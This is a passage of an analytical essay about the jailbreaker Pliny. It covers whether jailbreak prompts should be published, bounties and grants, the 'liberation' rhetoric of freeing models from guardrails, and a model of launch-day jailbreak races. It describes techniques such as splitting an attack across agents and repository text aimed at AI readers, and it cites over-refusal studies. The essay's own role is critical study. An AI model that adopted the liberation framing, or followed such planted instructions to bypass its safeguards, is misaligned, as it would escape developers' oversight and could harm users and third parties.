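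R1 quite plausibly learned about Pliny from its training data, but the evidence for the rest of the claim is thin. Nobody outside DeepSeek had inspected that data, and R1 could have learned his name from news articles or X posts without being trained on the repository. The request also included instructions for how the model should behave, so R1 may just have been following them, as many models did with DAN. The article's "confirmation" is one of Figueroa's own posts on X. Romano's timing doesn't settle the question either, since a lag of several months is normal for anything a model learns in training.

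Because R1 is an open-weight model, anyone could test whether Pliny's repository matters by running the model offline and sending the same request with an invented name in place of his. If the invented name worked equally well, the repository would have contributed little to the result. Figueroa and Pliny don't report this comparison.

The "Pliny divider" could be better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to invent an odd string of symbols by chance. According to the notes to Latent Space's podcast, the divider is so deeply embedded in models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages, but the notes don't name a model or include an example message. A convincing example would need the whole conversation, to rule out the user, a web search or the assistant's saved memory as the divider's source.

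Some of this may be deliberate. The podcast's topics included "weight-space seeds", which sounds like text planted for future models to learn. ghtrends' *A prompt archive with live prompt-injection risk* also warns that the introduction to CL4R1T4S contains instructions aimed at any AI system that reads it. These instructions could affect a coding assistant today, even if it was never trained on them.

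### Should jailbreakers publish their prompts?

Supporters of publishing jailbreaks argue that it spreads knowledge and gets flaws fixed faster. A developer can read a published jailbreak, reproduce it and block it, and can't easily deny that it exists. A small company that can't afford a red team can test its chatbot with prompts from L1B3RT4S for free. BT6, the hacker group that Pliny and John V represent, isn't interested in work if it can't publish the data.

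The main objection to publishing jailbreak prompts is that they also work for people who could never have written them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how jailbreak detectors perform as attacks change, makes a similar assumption by simulating novices who use whatever works and mostly pick prompts with many votes on Jailbreak Chat. Nobody seems to have measured how often real novices misuse a published prompt.

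Developers don't always fix a jailbreak after it is published. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a jailbreak posted publicly for an older DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company can block a known prompt on models it runs itself, but it can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. People with downloaded copies, though, can use a tool like OBLITERATUS instead of a prompt, so published prompts matter more to those who use these models through a website or app.

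Jailbreaks can be shared without being made fully public. In June 2026, 0DIN made more than 800 jailbreak reports available through PyRIT to people with an access key. Each report lists the severity, the affected models and the date of disclosure. This gives defenders much of what L1B3RT4S offers and makes casual copying harder, but it excludes hobbyists without a key and gives the discoverer a smaller audience. Public jailbreakers also occasionally withhold methods, including one in July 2026.

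The case for publishing looks strongest for system prompts, which show users how a company has instructed its product and mostly contain nothing dangerous. It is weaker for a working jailbreak of a model that nobody is going to fix.

GitHub has not taken a public position on the collections. Its rules, as revised in 2021, allow security research that attackers could also use, but forbid using the site to support ongoing attacks. GitHub wrote them with malware and software flaws in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply them to a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave. GitHub is not known to have removed any of Pliny's three collections, and researchers were still downloading CL4R1T4S in the summer of 2026. Copyright might give companies a better argument, at least against CL4R1T4S, because they wrote most of the text that Pliny distributes there under a free-software licence.

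## Who pays the jailbreakers, and for what?

Pliny gives his prompts away, and his documented sources of income are grants from technology investors and contract work, some of it reportedly for OpenAI. The amounts he has received are not public, so it is hard to say whether jailbreaking earns him a good living. Less famous jailbreakers can win contest prizes, and AI developers have offered bounties of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

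| Money | Date | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz's grant to Pliny | June 2025 | Not public | "Not an investment" |
| Marc Andreessen's personal grant to Pliny | Unknown | Not public | Reportedly none |
| Andreessen's gift to the Truth Terminal bot | July 2024 | $50,000 in Bitcoin | None reported |
| HackAPrompt 2.0 prizes | 2025 | $500,000 advertised | Contestants attack set targets |
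| Pliny's contract work for OpenAI | Unknown | Not public | Unknown |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | May 2025 | Up to $25,000 | By invitation, for a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | $25,000 | First universal jailbreak only, under a secrecy agreement |

### Grants from investors

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, gives grants to people who work on open-source AI outside the major labs. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced eight recipients on 26 June 2025, including Pliny, and described his work as "researching AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". Most of the other grants went to software projects and to the makers of benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real programming problems. Two went to experimenters more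 like Pliny: Andy Ayrey, who created a bot called Truth Terminal, and the pseudonymous Janus, who explores how models behave and whether they might be conscious.

The firm published no amounts. Because the money was a grant, a16z presumably has no claim on Pliny's earnings. The firm didn't mention any work he had to do in return in its announcement, though a private agreement could contain conditions.

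*Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, which launched a16z's programme, shows more clearly what the firm hoped to get. It argued that people doing valuable work on open-source AI often couldn't afford to finish or maintain it, partly because of the cost of computing. Its examples included research on the security of language models and "removing censorship from LLM outputs". Pliny released OBLITERATUS, a tool that removes such censorship, about eight months after his grant. The money may have helped, but similar tools already existed, so he could probably have built his without it.

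Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has reportedly also given Pliny an unrestricted personal grant. TIME's short print entry on Pliny (2025) doesn't mention any payments. People may have confused a personal gift with the firm's grant, since Andreessen's name is on both.

But Andreessen had made a personal gift to another of the firm's grant recipients before. In July 2024 he talked publicly on X with Truth Terminal, Ayrey's bot, and offered it a grant. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the bot's posts asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. Ayrey said the bot wrote its own posts but that he filtered them before they went out, so a person had at least approved the request.

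Ayrey therefore received a personal gift first and a grant from the firm about a year later, which makes two separate payments to Pliny more plausible. The amounts are harder to infer, because Andreessen chose $50,000 in response to a particular list of requests and may have given Pliny much more or much less.

### Tokens with a famous name on them

Truth Terminal's posts in July 2024 also described a plan for a cryptocurrency token that only people who had engaged enough with the bot could buy. In October 2024, before that token existed, an anonymous user launched one called Goatseus Maximus, based on a joke religion from the bot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted it, and people sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, which was worth more than a million dollars for a while.

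Anyone can create a token with Pliny's name or picture in minutes without asking him, so its existence wouldn't show that he issued or approved it. Its market value wouldn't show what he earned either. He could also make money from a stranger's token if buyers sent him some of their tokens, as happened with Truth Terminal. Good evidence would be a statement from Pliny or a transfer to a wallet he is known to control.

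His profile also lists a venture called LYSIOS, but that isn't evidence of income, so the venture doesn't belong in the table.

### HackAPrompt and the Pliny track

HackAPrompt is a contest in which people try to break AI models on set challenges. It first ran in 2023. For the second contest, the organiser, Learn Prompting, announced $100,000 in prizes and five tracks, from one for beginners to one on future attacks involving AI agents and external tools. The advertised prize fund later grew to $500,000.

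HackAPrompt may not have paid out all the prize money it advertised. It says on its website that it has given away more than $100,000, but it is unclear when it last updated that number or whether it includes prizes from the first contest. The jailbreakers who entered may therefore have received well under half a million dollars between them.

One track had Pliny's name on it, which would have brought the organisers some of his audience. He had over 100,000 followers on X by late August 2025, according to TIME. It is not clear whether the organisers paid him for his name or his help, but they did publish every submission, which he and BT6 say matters to them. The dataset on HackAPrompt's page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, has about 16,900 rows.

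The organisers' chart of results compares seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5. Its scale stops at 23%, so even the weakest model apparently resisted more than three quarters of the attempts. This overstates how secure the models are, because anyone could enter, many of the submissions were presumably first drafts or wild guesses, and people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice people learn from their failures, which should make persistence even more effective.

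As a sponsor, OpenAI helped pay for HackAPrompt, a contest with a track named after Pliny. Such a contest can help an AI company because it produces thousands of attacks at once, all aimed at known targets, and both failed and successful attacks are useful for training a classifier.

Prizes may matter less to contestants than the work that contests can lead to. HackAPrompt promotes AI red teaming as "the next big career in Generative AI" and features Valen Tagliabue, who came from psychology, started red teaming in 2023 and won the first contest. HackAPrompt needs contestants, so it has a reason to promote such stories. But Tagliabue's case is consistent with that of Alex Albert, whose job at Anthropic was probably worth far more than any prize offered to jailbreakers in 2023.

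### Contracts, and the contracts they refuse

Pliny was already doing some paid red teaming when VentureBeat interviewed him in 2024. But when it asked whether any government or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks from him, he answered, "I don't believe so!"

The market for chatbot jailbreaks is quite different from the market for iPhone jailbreaks. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought software flaws and sold them to governments, offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely without the owner touching anything. A buyer could use that to read someone's messages. A chatbot jailbreak usually gets its user some text, and a buyer who waits a few days may find a similar one online for free. Jailbreaks that give access to a model's most dangerous abilities could be worth more, especially now that models can find and exploit software flaws, but there seems to be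 no public price for one on the private market.

Pliny has reportedly done contract work for OpenAI too, but the dates, tasks and fees are not public. OpenAI once banned his account, then restored it. If he was right when he told VentureBeat that no provider had ever banned him, the ban came after that interview.

The ban shows how much power a developer has over a jailbreaker who wants to get paid. OpenAI can offer him work, and it can also cut off his access to the models his reputation depends on. A ban wouldn't necessarily stop him, since he could open another account or borrow one, but it would make an employer's goodwill more valuable. There is no good evidence that OpenAI used the ban as leverage, and restoring the account suggests it didn't want a long fight.

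BT6 says it turns down work. According to the notes to Latent Space's podcast, Pliny and John V have refused jobs from large companies and objected to bounties from Anthropic that would have kept the data closed. The notes don't include the names of those companies or any fees, and they read like an advertisement for the group, so it is hard to know how much money was at stake or whether the two refused firm offers or just didn't reply to enquiries.

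Pliny's decision to sit out a $30,000 bounty in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge is the only refusal with a dollar figure attached, and he gave up only a chance of winning it. If he thought he had a one in five chance, the bounty was worth about $6,000 to him before he counted the days of work. That is still a real amount for a freelancer, and the refusal is consistent with what BT6 says about open data. But as a famous jailbreaker, he also had a reputation to lose if he entered and failed in public.

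### What is a universal jailbreak worth?

Developers have raised their bounties for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. The second offer was for attacks on unreleased classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave selected testers early access through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

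In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer. A single prompt had to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts, and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Applicants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and everything they found. Both companies' rates are from 2025, and bounties may have gone up since.

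At first sight, then, a jailbreaker who posts a universal jailbreak on launch day is throwing away $25,000. That is usually wrong, for a few reasons:

- The bounties cover a narrow set of dangerous subjects. Getting explicit song lyrics out of GPT-4o would have earned nothing under either programme.
- A prompt that works on most requests may still fail on the subjects with the strongest protection. Developers often put separate classifiers on biology, for example.
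- Testers need an invitation, and the company decides whether a result qualifies.
- Only one person can be first. Someone who spends three weeks on the problem and finishes second might get nothing.

Many people who post jailbreaks on launch day therefore probably give up no bounty. The choice is harder for someone who has a single prompt that reliably gets a model to answer a whole set of biological questions. They can take the bounty and stay quiet, or publish something that could be dangerous and hope that fame earns them more.

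Fame might well pay better than bounties over time. A launch-day post earns no fee, but it adds to a reputation that can lead to grants, contracts and invitations. Pliny's known income fits this pattern, because neither a16z's grant nor his contract work seems to have been payment for a particular jailbreak. A bounty hunter who signs a secrecy agreement gets cash and perhaps a line of thanks, but can't show the public what they did.

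OpenAI's bounty gave nearly everything to the first finisher, whereas a scientist or public jailbreaker who comes second usually loses only part of the reward. So the strongest financial reward for being first in this field ironically comes from a developer, for work that the public never sees.

### Who benefits?

Andreessen Horowitz opposes much proposed regulation of AI. In 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill. The firm also funds Pliny, who says that a common safety measure doesn't work. He told VentureBeat in 2024 that he hoped his jailbreaks would show guardrails and content filters to be "relatively fruitless endeavors".

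Pliny's work does not clearly help the firm politically. If people can break a closed model within hours, closed models look less safe compared with open-weight ones, and restricting open-weight models is harder to justify. That would suit a16z, which has invested in companies that release open-weight models. But a legislator could conclude from the same jailbreak that the developer should not have been allowed to release the model. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and neither gains from headlines about how quickly Pliny broke its latest model.

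a16z's investment in Promptfoo, the maker of the "Pliny plugin", may be more relevant. The firm led Promptfoo's first funding round in 2024. Promptfoo doesn't have to pay for Pliny's prompts, so a grant that gives Pliny more time to write them could indirectly benefit a company a16z partly owned. Nothing suggests that anyone at a16z considered this when choosing the grants, and the stated purpose of supporting open-source work is enough to explain the grant.

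Public jailbreakers do a good deal of free work for developers. In 2024, Pliny called public red teaming a service and said that "in a way we're helping do their job for them." When developers do pay, they usually want secrecy. In 2023, OpenAI offered to pay outside red teamers who joined its network, but warned that projects often came with nondisclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely.

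Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A working method for getting biological weapons advice should not be on X while the developer is still trying to block it. But secrecy terms can last long after the fix, and they let a company decide which failures its customers hear about. Testers who hope for another contract also have a reason to soften their criticism. The open data that Pliny and John V demand would solve this problem, but it would also expose some material that probably should stay private.

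### Did the money change what they attack or say?

Contests and bounties influence what jailbreakers attack almost by definition, because the organisers choose the models and the forbidden questions. HackAPrompt's Pliny track drew thousands of attempts on models that included Claude 3.5, which first came out in 2024. Few people would have got much attention on X for breaking that model in the summer of 2025. Prize money can therefore draw jailbreakers away from the newest release, and bounties also steer them towards biology and chemistry.

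There is no comparable evidence that grants or contracts changed Pliny's behaviour. He had publicly expressed a low opinion of guardrails more than a year before a16z announced its grant. About six weeks after the announcement, he jailbroke OpenAI's gpt-oss, and in July 2026 he posted about Grok 4.5, from Musk's AI company. a16z had invested in both developers, and he evidently did not spare them. A grant could still have made him more prolific or less inclined to criticise a16z, but his posts alone wouldn't reveal either effect.

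OpenAI's contract is harder to assess because its dates are unknown. With the dates, someone could compare how soon Pliny posted about OpenAI's models before, during and after the work, using his posts about Anthropic's and Google's models as a control. If he slowed down only on OpenAI's models, that would suggest the contract mattered, though better guardrails at OpenAI could also explain it.

A contract would most likely keep a jailbreaker quiet about a model. When a jailbreaker posts nothing about a new model, followers can't tell whether they failed to break it, lost interest, or broke it weeks earlier under a secrecy agreement. Jailbreakers could clear up much of this uncertainty by listing who has paid them and which models they have agreed not to discuss, without revealing any method or fee.

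## What do they mean by "liberation"?

Pliny told Latent Space that getting wealthy "was never the goal" and that liberation is "central" to what he does. He uses the word for at least three things: freeing users from a company's judgement about what they may see, freeing information, and freeing the model itself. Each needs its own argument, and some of the arguments are much better than others. For example, someone can think adults should be able to get frank medical answers without believing that ChatGPT is being held captive.

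The claim about users is mostly a complaint about who decides what is moral. In his December interview, Pliny objects to developers who see themselves as arbiters "of morality itself" and calls himself a white hat who serves "the people first". These quotes come from TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), which is machine-made and may have some words wrong.

He repeated the old hacker slogan that information "wants to be free", and added that it probably should be in most cases, with maybe a few exceptions, which he didn't name. But someone has to choose those exceptions, which leads back to the question of who decides.

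In his 2024 interview with VentureBeat, he said that a new jailbreak felt like "liberating the AI". He also wanted people to remove its "chains", partly to make a later conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

People often treat freeing information and freeing the model as the same thing. In *The AI jailbreakers*, a Guardian podcast episode with the journalist Jamie Bartlett, a speaker describes people who see company decisions as "a kind of information jail" and think their job is to get the model out.

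### From the model to the mind

In 2024 Pliny talked about the AI's freedom and his own stubbornness. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat. He described each jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. He also talked about users, who got jokes, songs, and medical and financial analysis from jailbreaks.

By December 2025 he was talking much more about users' minds. He told TWiT that chatbots had become "exocortexes", or extensions of the brain, for more than a billion people, and that those people therefore deserved an "ingredient list" of what was in the chatbots. On Latent Space he said liberation was about "our minds too", because he expected people and AI to grow together until the freedom of one depended on the freedom of the other. He still summed up his message on TWiT as "set him free", but he now wanted to free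 the model partly to free its users, since one reason he gave was that the model is our exocortex.

This change appears across one written interview and two podcasts, so the interviewers' questions could explain much of it. There is even less evidence for 2026, because Pliny doesn't seem to have given a comparable interview that year and jailbreak announcements leave little room to explain his philosophy. His main release that spring, OBLITERATUS, fits both the emphasis on users and the older talk of freeing the model equally well.

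### Do attackers just switch models?

Pliny's main argument against guardrails goes roughly like this:

1. A serious attacker who can't break a closed model will switch to an open-weight one.
2. Anyone can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model and train it further for a malicious task.
3. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones.
4. So guardrails on closed models prevent little real harm.

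He concedes that the third premise matters. He told TWiT that it might be "a different story" if the labs were so far ahead of open-weight models that they could keep control of the dangerous abilities. But even a short lead can be useful. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations that could use it to find and patch security holes. An attacker who has to wait for an open-weight equivalent will find some of those holes closed. If the guardrails on the public version hold, they help protect that head start.

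The first premise has a problem too. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a cyberattack. Pliny explained on Latent Space that they had one jailbroken agent split the job into pieces that each looked innocent and hand them to other agents, a technique he had described publicly eleven months earlier. The guardrails failed, which supports him. But these capable attackers could have used an open-weight model, and they went to the trouble of deceiving a closed one.

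Guardrails don't stop everyone. Researchers writing for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, note that jailbreaks get past even Anthropic's restrictions on biology, which are among the strictest. The reply to Pliny is that guardrails still make an attack take longer and need more skill, as his own experience suggests. In 2024 he listed products that wiped the whole conversation among the hardest to break. On TWiT he said that companies that had trained on his prompts were "a little harder" to break with a single message, though a few more steps usually got him through. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, he cleared about four of eight levels with a modified old template before a bug in the interface let him click through the rest.

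The argument is fairly convincing about determined experts but much less so about everyone else. A few extra steps are little obstacle to Pliny, who says he spends hours a day with these models, but they might well stop a fifteen-year-old, or someone who is angry or curious. Such people could download an open-weight model instead, but some give up when the first attempt fails, and nobody seems to know how many.

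### Is public jailbreaking a service?

Pliny calls public red teaming a service partly on safety grounds. He argues that models have dangerous weaknesses whether or not anyone looks for them, and that the companies don't have enough researchers to find them all. He concludes that outsiders who break models in public make it more likely that someone fixes a flaw before it does serious damage.

John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups collect material from the BASI server to build their guardrails, which he found hilarious.

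But the service depends on somebody fixing the flaw. Pliny told TWiT he was a little surprised that many of his techniques still worked a year after he published them, sometimes on models from companies he had never attacked before. In those cases, his methods had been available to everyone for a year, and the defenders had done little in response.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with the previous one, because helping companies repair guardrails isn't much of a service if guardrails are a "fruitless" endeavour. Pliny reconciles the two by redefining safety. He calls his work "danger research", and says its purpose is to map what models can do, including the "dark corners", as quickly as possible. He thinks society should then reduce the harm in the physical world, for example by restricting sales of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in methamphetamine, instead of worrying about the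 recipe. When clients hire him and John V, the two recommend changing the system around the model before any retraining, so that an AI agent can't leak somebody's credit card number.

The credit card advice is good ordinary security practice. The pseudoephedrine example is less helpful than it looks, because it involves a physical ingredient that a government can control, and malware has no such ingredient. Other researchers could often learn what a model can do from a description of the result, without a prompt that works for anyone who pastes it.

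A jailbreak can also lead to users losing access to the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By the end of that week it had shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. It is unclear whether this was related to Pliny's own jailbreak of Fable 5. The withdrawal was temporary, but it was a bad outcome for anyone who wants to free users from a company's judgement, because the government's judgement was stricter.

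### What filters cost honest users

A filter usually has little information about who sent a request, so it blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and the people who sent them don't get help they were entitled to. Pliny concludes that the filters should be much weaker or removed. His best example, which he gave on TWiT, is a man who ran a nonprofit developing AI agents for chemistry research, and who Pliny thought was a chemistry professor. The man could no longer use Claude for his work because a classifier kept blocking his requests, so Pliny jailbroke the model and got him the information.

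Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, seems to have become less common in general. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Of these, 5,914 were harmless prompts from tests of over-refusal, which typically use questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The researchers found the classic tests "close to saturated", meaning that current models now rarely fail them.

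That doesn't help the chemist much, since his questions would have resembled dangerous ones in substance as well as wording. Tests can also miss half-refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of training models to refuse fewer harmless requests, human judges had to count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information. A user who gets three paragraphs of general advice instead of an answer may not realise that the model has refused.

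Some refusals also look more like corporate caution than safety. The door-in-the-face researchers built 60 questions that asked a model to name, purely as an opinion, a real institution that deserved some negative verdict. They kept only questions that Anthropic's Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, so the set can't show how often this happens. But the model does sometimes decline to give an opinion that a newspaper columnist would give without much thought. Pliny's complaint about companies as arbiters is most persuasive for refusals like these.

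An alternative to jailbreaking is to give professionals a less restricted version of a model after checking who they are, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Pliny answers that even well-known independent researchers struggle to get such access. This is a serious objection, because a company's list of approved users will probably favour other companies over a freelancer with a pseudonym. But it supports improving access schemes rather than removing the filter for everyone.

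Freeing the user can also harm somebody else. VentureBeat asked Pliny about the fake images of Taylor Swift that people had made by jailbreaking Microsoft's image generator. He replied by asking whether the user, the developer or the model is responsible if someone requests "a pop star drinking" and the result looks like Swift. That's a fair question about an accident, but the user's responsibility is much clearer when they break the guardrail on purpose.

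### Does a jailbreak free the model?

The argument about "chains" is that AI may one day be sentient and may treat people as enemies if they have kept it restrained until then, so they should loosen the restraints now. Pliny hopes that people will eventually collaborate with AI, and he describes jailbreaking as forming a bond with an "alien intelligence".

In *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, Hawking (2026) gives the standard sceptical reply, writing about a website that claims to put models through a virtual torture chamber. He argues that pain requires consciousness, which current models don't have in any meaningful sense, so the site is only getting them to recombine the torture fiction in their training data. Pliny's argument could still hold, because it doesn't require today's models to feel anything. Pliny also doesn't simply accept a model's claims of suffering as true. He told TWiT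 about a voice model that kept outputting statements that it was trapped and wanted him to feel its pain. He found this disturbing, but offered it as a case of "AI psychosis", a risk to the user.

A bigger difficulty is that a jailbroken model isn't free in any obvious sense. It still follows instructions, but the jailbreaker's instead of the developer's. If a model did have interests, they might include refusing some requests, and a jailbreak would override that. There is also no evidence that guardrails would make a future AI resentful, and it could just as easily learn from thousands of published jailbreaks that people lie to it.

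### Whose machine is it?

The iPhone makes jailbreakers' talk of freedom sound more natural. In July 2010, despite Apple's opposition, the Librarian of Congress granted a copyright exemption that let people jailbreak their phones to run software they had obtained lawfully. The exemption was fairly narrow. It protected people from one kind of copyright claim, but did not oblige Apple to help them or to leave the security holes unpatched. It also covered only jailbreaking itself, not distributing the tools for it.

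The moral case for iPhone jailbreaking was that people who bought a phone should decide what runs on it. ChatGPT users have bought nothing comparable, because the model stays on OpenAI's computers. On Latent Space, Pliny compared the contest to a library where the companies restrict some sections and the jailbreakers keep finding new ways to move the ladders. That is a better comparison than the phone, although the jailbreakers don't own the library.

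The ownership argument is much stronger for open-weight models. Someone who downloads Llama and removes its refusals is in nearly the same position as someone who jailbreaks their own iPhone, apart from any licence restrictions. They could still use it to do harm, as they could with any tool they own.

Pliny's talk of exocortexes can be read as an attempt to make up for the missing ownership. If a chatbot is part of how you think, a company that controls it has some control over your mind, whoever owns the computers. This has some force, given how many people now consult chatbots about their decisions. But his comparison is with an ingredient list, which tells you what you are eating without giving you the right to change the recipe. The argument therefore supports CL4R1T4S better than it supports breaking the model.

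### What ordinary jailbreakers say

The best evidence on why people do this comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, for which Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for more names. The interviewees included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

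The researchers used grounded theory, a method that starts without a hypothesis and builds an explanation from what people say. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, nearly an hour per person, and asked interviewees to demonstrate an attack if they were willing. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into broader categories. By the 28th interview, new conversations were adding little.

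Most interviewees attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Curiosity was another common motive, and many worried about the harm that models could do. Asked about outside rewards, many mentioned social credit, including one whose rewritten rap song had reached about 100,000 people on Twitter, while another wanted to get hired.

The jailbreakers most often described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object to push around. A few compared it to a captive or servant, but they tended to cast themselves as the captor. One talked about forcing the model to correct what it had done. Another spoke of subjugating AI agents, then asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark. Only one of the published metaphors, about how hard it was to get the model to "break out", sounds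 much like liberation.

Pliny's personal motives fit this group well. He hates being told no, likes to win, and told Latent Space that he started out "just prompting and shitposting". His cause sets him apart. One interviewee was as sure as Pliny that guardrails fail but drew almost the opposite lesson. He wanted people to see models "break down immediately" against a clever opponent so that they wouldn't believe Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could keep more powerful AI under control. He saw weak guardrails as a reason to be more afraid of AI, while Pliny sees them as a reason to stop relying on guardrails and explore faster.

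The interviews took place before Pliny began, when jailbreaking paid little and had no celebrities. The researchers chose not to count how many people held each view. Today's hobbyists may talk about liberation much more than the 28 interviewees did, perhaps because they learned the word from Pliny. There doesn't seem to be a newer study of the same kind.

### What the word does for a jailbreaker

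Describing jailbreaking as liberation can help a jailbreaker even if every argument for liberation is wrong. Pliny often tests a new jailbreak by asking for a methamphetamine recipe, because he can easily check the answer. This would otherwise seem a clever and slightly seedy trick, but people respond to it differently when it is presented as part of a cause. When the TWiT host Leo Laporte interviewed him, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis compared guardrails to a demand in the 1470s that the Pope censor printing. Laporte said afterwards that he saw nothing wrong with the work and "everything right with it", and his guest Mike Elgan was fascinated by "the mission behind it".

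A cause also gives people without much technical skill something to join. John V compared Pliny to King Arthur and the members of BT6 to the knights of the round table. The reader of Schneier's blog who likened Pliny to Diogenes also described Fable 5 as Prometheus, shackled by safety classifiers. Laporte put the BASI server at more than 100,000 members, over twice the figure Latent Space gave the same month, but it is hard to say how many followers came for the cause. Plenty of the members may just want prompts that work.

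The language also changes how people see a developer's response to a jailbreak. Pliny and John V say that safety training "lobotomizes" models, and Andreessen Horowitz, which gave Pliny a grant, has called refusals censorship. When a company blocks a published jailbreak, most programmers would say it has patched a flaw, but someone who thinks of the model as a captive would say it has locked the model up again. The developer is then open to criticism either way, because leaving the flaw open makes guardrails seem useless and closing it makes the company seem like a censor.

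Developers use a loaded word of their own, "safety", which Pliny complains has become "dirty". The word can cover both refusing to help with a biological weapon and refusing to write a rude song. One of the 28 interviewees made the same distinction in early 2023 or just before. He thought stopping a customer service bot from saying offensive things was commercially important, but he was less convinced that it had any deeper importance.

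## Which models and techniques does the race favour?

Jailbreakers who want to be first have a reason to start with famous models, to hurry, and to use whatever methods already work. Someone who only wanted to free AI models would have no particular reason to do the first two. Simple arithmetic shows how strong these incentives could be. The public record matches that arithmetic only loosely, and OpenAI's most popular launch in years is the clearest mismatch.

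### The arithmetic of a race

Suppose a jailbreaker attacking a new model succeeds at a steady rate of m times an hour, and all their rivals together succeed at a rate of r. A rate of 0.5 means a success takes two hours on average, though it could take ten minutes or all day. The chance that the jailbreaker succeeds first is their share of the combined rate, m/(m + r).

If the method needs T hours of preparation after the release, the jailbreaker can be first only if no rival succeeds during those hours. The chance of that is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of being first is e^(−rT) × m/(m + r).

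Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreaker's hourly success rate m is 0.5 and the combined rate of all rivals r is 0.25, so the first rival to succeed takes four hours on average. A jailbreaker who reuses an old method with no preparation has a 0.5/0.75, or 67%, chance of being first. With a new method that is just as quick but needs ten hours of preparation, the chance falls to about 5%.

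Even if the new method worked as soon as it was ready, it would win only 8% of the time, because a rival would usually have finished during the ten hours needed to prepare it. An old template could become so much less effective that it took nearly 70 hours on average to work, and it would still match the new method's 5% win rate.

Ten hours is a plausible figure for serious work. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert red teaming to find its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer. In the invented example, six hours of preparation would give a 15% chance of being first. Most launch-day posts show something easier than a universal jailbreak, so the work behind them probably takes less time.

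The size of the audience matters too. The next table, again with invented figures, multiplies the chance of being first by the number of people who might read about the jailbreak. That number is a million for the famous model and 20,000 for the obscure one. So few rivals work on the obscure model that they take 100 hours on average to break it.

| | Famous model | Obscure model |
|---|---|---|
| Reused method, chance of being first | 67% | 98% |
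| Reused method, expected readers | 667,000 | 19,600 |
| New method (ten hours), chance of being first | 5.5% | 89% |
| New method (ten hours), expected readers | 55,000 | 17,700 |

A jailbreaker does much better by targeting the famous model, even with the slow method. Rivals would have to become about a hundred times faster before a jailbreaker with a reused method did better on the obscure model. Using a new method is much less of a disadvantage on the obscure model, where ten hours of preparation hardly matter.

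This calculation assumes that only the first person gets attention, which is probably wrong. Scientists who come second receive about 80% as many citations as those who come first. If a jailbreaker who came second also kept 80% of the audience, the reused method would bring in 93% of the maximum on the famous model and the new method 81%. The advantage of reuse would shrink from twelvefold to about 15%. The advantage of famous models would hardly change, because coming second on one still reaches far more people than coming first on an obscure one. The calculation therefore supports a firmer prediction about which models people attack than about how they attack them.

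T also includes only the hours after a release. A jailbreaker can develop a method between releases, test it on last year's models and save it for the next launch. On this account, a launch-day post will rarely contain a method invented that day, even if its author is very inventive the rest of the year.

### Which releases went without a post?

Pliny seems to prepare for big launches. When people expected a new ChatGPT model from OpenAI, he posted "time for a spirit quest", according to the newsletter Control Plane, whose author took the post as a hint that he was about to attack the model. That is one person's reading of a joke, but a jailbreaker who picked models at random would have no need to follow release rumours.

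Looking at which models he left alone would be a better test, but those are hard to identify because he may have posted about a model without anyone reporting it. The table lists some notable releases from the second half of 2026, most of them taken from the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, who tries out nearly every new model (Willison, 2026).

| Release | When | What it is | Launch-day post by Pliny |
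|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By early September | Update to Fable 5 | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | OpenAI's flagship | No clear record |
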